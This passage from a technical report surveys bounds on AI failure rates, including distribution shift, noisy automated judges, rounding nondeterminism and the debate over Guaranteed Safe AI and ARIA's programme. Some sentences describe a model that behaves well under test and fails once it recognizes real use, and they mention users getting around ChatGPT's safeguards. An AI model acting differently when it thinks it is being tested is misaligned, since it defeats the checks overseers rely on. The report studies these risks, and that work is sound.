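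A safety claim needs an upper limit, which is much harder to get. The probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ both sum to 1, so $Q$ cannot draw every possible text more often than $P$ does. Among the texts that $Q$ draws no more often than $P$, failures are at least as hard to find as with plain sampling. Unless someone proves that these texts include no failures, $n$ draws from $Q$ cannot support a general upper limit much below $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For the 1,000 prompts in the rare-word example, this is 0.3%, or 600 times the estimate.

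Extrapolation would give an upper limit if somebody proved that the tail has the assumed shape or is no heavier, but none of these studies proves this for a trained language model. Ideal splitting is unbiased, so the same lower limit applies to it, but GA-AMLS is unbiased only for the distribution it has fitted to the internal vectors.

### Explanations in place of samples

Wu and Hilton argue that estimating the probability of some rare events requires understanding the network's computation rather than searching better. Their example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$.

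Some safety problems may resemble this one. A model might behave well in tests and badly only when it recognizes real use from a cue that testers cannot find or reproduce. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internals. QLD is an early attempt at such an estimate, and it does not need any input that causes the failure.

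Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. Training against an estimate computed from the model's internals could reduce failures that no search has found. However, it might lower the estimate by making its assumptions false without removing the failures, so someone would have to recheck the assumptions afterwards.

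So far, the evidence that explanations can give more accurate estimates than sampling comes from simpler networks. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, Wilson Wu and colleagues showed in 2026 that the distribution of values in a wide network with random weights and Gaussian inputs can be tracked layer by layer without running any samples, and that this can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events. Training creates dependencies between neurons that random weights lack, and an estimate that presumes independence can miss the combination that causes a failure. Even the estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the hash function would be wrong if the designer had secretly added a rule that gives the chosen output for one input in a million.

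## When the assumed probabilities are wrong

Every bound so far depends on assumptions about probabilities, such as the strength of the noise, the mix of prompts, the error rate of a judge or the token probabilities that a computer calculates. If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid, but it applies to a different system from the one in use.

### Guarding against a set of noise distributions

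An engineer who is unsure of the noise distribution can replace it with a set of plausible ones, such as a p-box, and prove a bound for the worst of them. This guarantee, called distributionally robust, holds as long as the true distribution is in the set.

The simplest sets keep the shape of the distribution and let its parameters vary. A contaminated set is broader. It contains every mixture

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q,$$

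where $P$ is the assumed distribution and $Q$ can be any distribution at all, so a share $\alpha$ of the noise may be as bad as possible.

Other sets are centred on the empirical distribution, which gives each of $n$ recorded values the probability $1/n$, and contain every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of it. A common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

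In the earlier plant, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2 and the controller steers the state back to 0, so the state after each step equals the noise. A state outside ±1 is unsafe. Suppose the engineer has recorded 1,000 noise values, all between −0.7 and 0.7. Any probability moved from these values to an unsafe state must move at least 0.3. With $\rho = 0.01$, the probability of an unsafe state is therefore at most $0.01/0.3$, or about 3.3%.

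| Assumption about the noise | Upper bound for one step | Upper bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.00006% | 0.06% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation up to 0.25 | 0.006% | 6% |
| The same, with a mean anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.016% | 15% |
| Gaussian as in the first row, but 0.1% of the noise can be anything | 0.1% | 63% |
| Within a distance of 0.01 of the 1,000 recorded values | 3.3% | practically 100% |

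The last column allows for the worst distribution at every step, so even a small allowance per step can make the bound for a long run useless. Interval Markov models can include the same uncertainty by widening their transition intervals, and they lose precision over time in the same way.

A much smaller radius in the last row would not be safe, because even if the noise is Gaussian, the empirical distribution of 1,000 draws is typically about 0.008 from the true distribution. The zero-failure bound gives 0.3% per step from the same recordings, but it holds only if future noise has the same distribution as the recorded noise.

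Variables can also depend on each other in unknown ways. Two sensors that each fail with probability 0.001 may also both fail at once with probability 0.001, because the same fog might blind both. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) handle this case. A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions, and an imprecise copula puts limits on that dependence. They pass these limits through the network together with limits on each input's distribution. The resulting bounds hold for every probability model that fits both sets of limits.

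### Learned controllers under many starting distributions

In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023) use a contaminated set of distributions to model a learned controller's starting states. They look for a performance level that the controller reaches with probability at least 95%, whichever distribution in the set the starting states follow.

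Their program trains three small networks to predict a controller's average reward from its starting state. A worst-case verifier searches for the starting state where the interval between the networks' highest and lowest predictions is widest. The program then simulates 200 more runs from a small box around that state and retrains the networks. After 20 rounds and 4,200 runs, the verifier computes the lowest prediction over the explored regions, and the program subtracts a margin from it to get the guaranteed level.

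The tests covered ten simulated tasks, including walking robots, with 4 to 47 input dimensions. The upper end of that range is far more than the four state variables that certificate searches have handled. In each task, at least 99.1% of 20,000 runs gave results above the computed level, and the target was 95%.

They also compared their intervals with conformal prediction when the test distribution differed from the calibration distribution. Plain conformal prediction fell short of 95% coverage on six of the ten tasks, while the new intervals always reached at least 99%. However, conformal coverage averaged 94.7% without the shift and 94.8% with it, so the shift was too mild to explain the shortfalls. The new intervals were about as wide as the conformal ones on some tasks and 35 times as wide on a simple pendulum. A robust version of conformal prediction shows more directly how robustness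 widens the intervals. On a task where a robot has to stand up, the average width was 143 for the plain version and rose from 167 to 297 for the robust version as the allowed shift grew.

The theorem behind the 95% assumes that the true distribution lies in the set and that training has minimized the loss exactly. Nobody can confirm the second assumption for a real network, so the computed levels are estimates that did well in tests. Those tests drew starting states uniformly, and the uniform distribution is in the set but is not its worst member. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises checking whether a distribution comes from the problem itself or was constructed, for example by sampling uniformly. The starting states of real robots may not be uniformly distributed.

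### When users send different prompts

Suppose a developer has shown that a language model fails on at most a share $p$ of prompts from a distribution $D$, but real users follow a distribution $D'$. The total-variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of prompts. The failure rate under $D'$ is then at most

$$p + d.$$

The two distributions share $1-d$ of their probability, and in the worst case the model fails on all of the remaining $d$ of $D'$. If 5% of real prompts are of a kind that the test never included, a tested limit of 1% therefore becomes 6%. In a two-layer specification (the prompt certificates described earlier), $d$ is also added to the share of risky prompts.

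The developer rarely knows $d$. Most long prompts occur only once, so two samples from the same distribution may share no prompts, and comparing them directly would wrongly give a distance of 1. The formula is therefore more useful for finding how large a shift a certificate can tolerate than for calculating the real failure rate.

When failures are rare, even a small $d$ makes up most of the limit. If the tested failure rate is one in a million, a shift of 0.01 raises the limit to about 1%, or 10,000 times the tested rate. A limit on the ratio of probabilities works better here. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate is at most ten in a million. This assumption is much stronger, because it requires that real use never include a prompt that the test could not have produced.

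Developers can also certify each type of request separately. Suppose the failure rate is at most 0.5% for coding questions and 4% for medical ones. The overall limit is then 0.85% if 10% of questions are medical, and 2.25% if 50% are. Developers can update the overall limit without new tests, provided that the prompts within each type stay the same. This method requires a separate sample for each type.

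*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers should assume the distribution will shift, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. For example, a self-driving car that completes a million test miles may face more aggressive drivers once people get used to it. The paper also notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its failures all lie in the part of $D'$ that the test misses, so the real failure rate can be as high as $d$ even after a perfect test.

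### Judges that miss failures

A certificate based on an automated judge bounds how often the judge objects, which can differ from how often the model fails. Let $R$ be the true failure rate, $TPR$ the share of failures that the judge flags and $FPR$ the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

$$R_J = FPR + (TPR - FPR)\,R$$

of all answers. If the model fails 5% of the time, and the judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it flags 3.95%. After 10,000 answers, the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 4.4%, which excludes the true rate. More answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

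Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have labelled. The judge labels the same answers, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of $TPR$ and $FPR$. The program certifies that $R$ is below a limit $\alpha$ if the judge's flag rate on a large set is below $FPR + (TPR-FPR)\,\alpha$ minus a margin for sampling error in all the estimates.

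Their main simulation uses a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose people find 20 failures among the 100 answers, and the judge flags 18 of them and 4 of the other 80. The model then passes if the judge flags fewer than 22.1% of the 10,000 answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 20.1%. A test with the human labels alone would allow at most 17 failures in 100, so the judge helps here. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a model with an estimated failure rate of up to 24.1% could pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. More judge labels would hardly reduce it, since 97% of the variance behind the margin comes from the 100 human labels.

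Using a poor judge is worse than using none. With a judge that catches 14 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 16 of the 80 good answers, the estimated failure rate would have to be below about 11% for the model to pass the test. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is good enough to help. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the test's behavior mostly matched this theory. A competing method, prediction-powered inference, usually certified good models more often. It uses the human labels to correct the judge's average directly, without a separate model of the judge's errors.

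Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the test limits false certificates to the chosen rate for finite samples. For a chosen rate of 5%, their theorem proves a weaker limit of 5% plus error terms that shrink as one over the square root of the sample sizes. With 20 labelled failures, one of these terms is 0.22 times a constant that the theorem does not specify, so the proof does not establish the 5% limit for any particular test. The rate of false certificates stayed close to 5% in their experiments, but the test relies on a Gaussian approximation that they say may lose precision when failures are rare.

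Safety tests often concern rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 human-labelled answers contains no failures 90% of the time, leaving no data to estimate $TPR$. Finding 20 failures would take about 20,000 labels. With only a few labelled failures, the judge may catch all of them by luck, and the formula then assigns zero uncertainty to the estimate of $TPR$. The correction also assumes that people agree on what a failure is and that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

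### Rounding differences between runs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. A server that handles many requests together may split a sum differently depending on how busy it is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores.

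For unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, if no score changes by more than $\eta$, each token's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, and the probability of an $n$-token text by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta n}$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 32 tokens, this factor is 1.9, so a proven 10% limit on the probability of failure rises to 19%. With $\eta = 0.001$, it rises to 10.7%. Top-k and greedy decoding have no such limit, because nearly tied tokens can swap places and the texts may then continue quite differently. Such swaps account for some of the changed labels in Larsen's greedy runs, described earlier.

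An operator can avoid the problem by fixing the order of all additions, which usually slows computation, and by verifying the same program that users will run. Otherwise the bound needs a margin like the one above. Comparing logged scores from the deployed and verified systems would show whether $\eta$ is realistic, but it cannot rule out a larger difference in the future.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

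Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world, not only its outputs. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof for all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, they also accept an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation increases, though it remains an estimate after any finite amount of computation.

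Tests alone arguably can't provide high assurance, because they depend on strong assumptions, such as future inputs resembling the test inputs. Bridge building provides an analogy. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a better theory of structures later brought failure rates below 0.4% per decade.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose AI. The proposal requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter for safety. For an assistant that writes messages and code for millions of people, this includes how those people react. Dalrymple and colleagues allow sets of world models when the probabilities are unknown, but this has the same problem as the noise table, on a larger scale. A set wide enough to contain the truth may also contain models in which a harmless-looking message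 causes a disaster, and the worst-case bound on the probability of harm is then close to 1.

Specifications have a similar problem. A rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalize in general. In arguing that advanced AI is dangerous, they also cite the difficulty of writing specifications that match what people intended.

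They reply that one can define harm for a particular setting, use several specifications together, and deliberately build a world model that overestimates what could go wrong. Tests also rest on assumptions, and a written world model at least lets others inspect its assumptions. A monitor could also compare observations with the world model while the system runs, with a verified backup controller available. This helps only if the monitor detects the mismatch before the harm occurs.

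These replies are convincing for systems with a narrow task and a well-understood environment. HACMS, a US defence research programme, showed that formally verified software can withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The replies are much less convincing for a general assistant, because nobody can list its relevant effects.

### What the UK programme has changed

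The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a related programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's original goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether other AI systems are safe to use in critical areas. In 2024, t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical and noted that formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

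In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project uses the model checker PRISM to analyse AI that manages business processes. Another develops safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

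Later that year ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, though existing projects continue. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that the programme had hoped to offer a safer alternative to open access to high-risk AI, but developers had released such AI openly anyway.

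Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software and models together with proofs, while people check the specifications and assumptions. The first application is cybersecurity, where ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software.

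This change avoids much of the dispute. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the software and of the attacker's powers, but not of society, and many of its requirements can be worst-case specifications again. Such a proof covers what an AI produces, not how the AI itself will behave. Probabilistic guarantees are still among the programme's aims, and Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales as one kind of certificate the tools should support.

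The programme's early results are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann describes having working systems with quantitative guarantees by the end of 2027 as a goal.

Dalrymple himself has come to doubt that guarantees will arrive in time, without conceding that they are impossible. He told The Guardian, as quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He sees controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.
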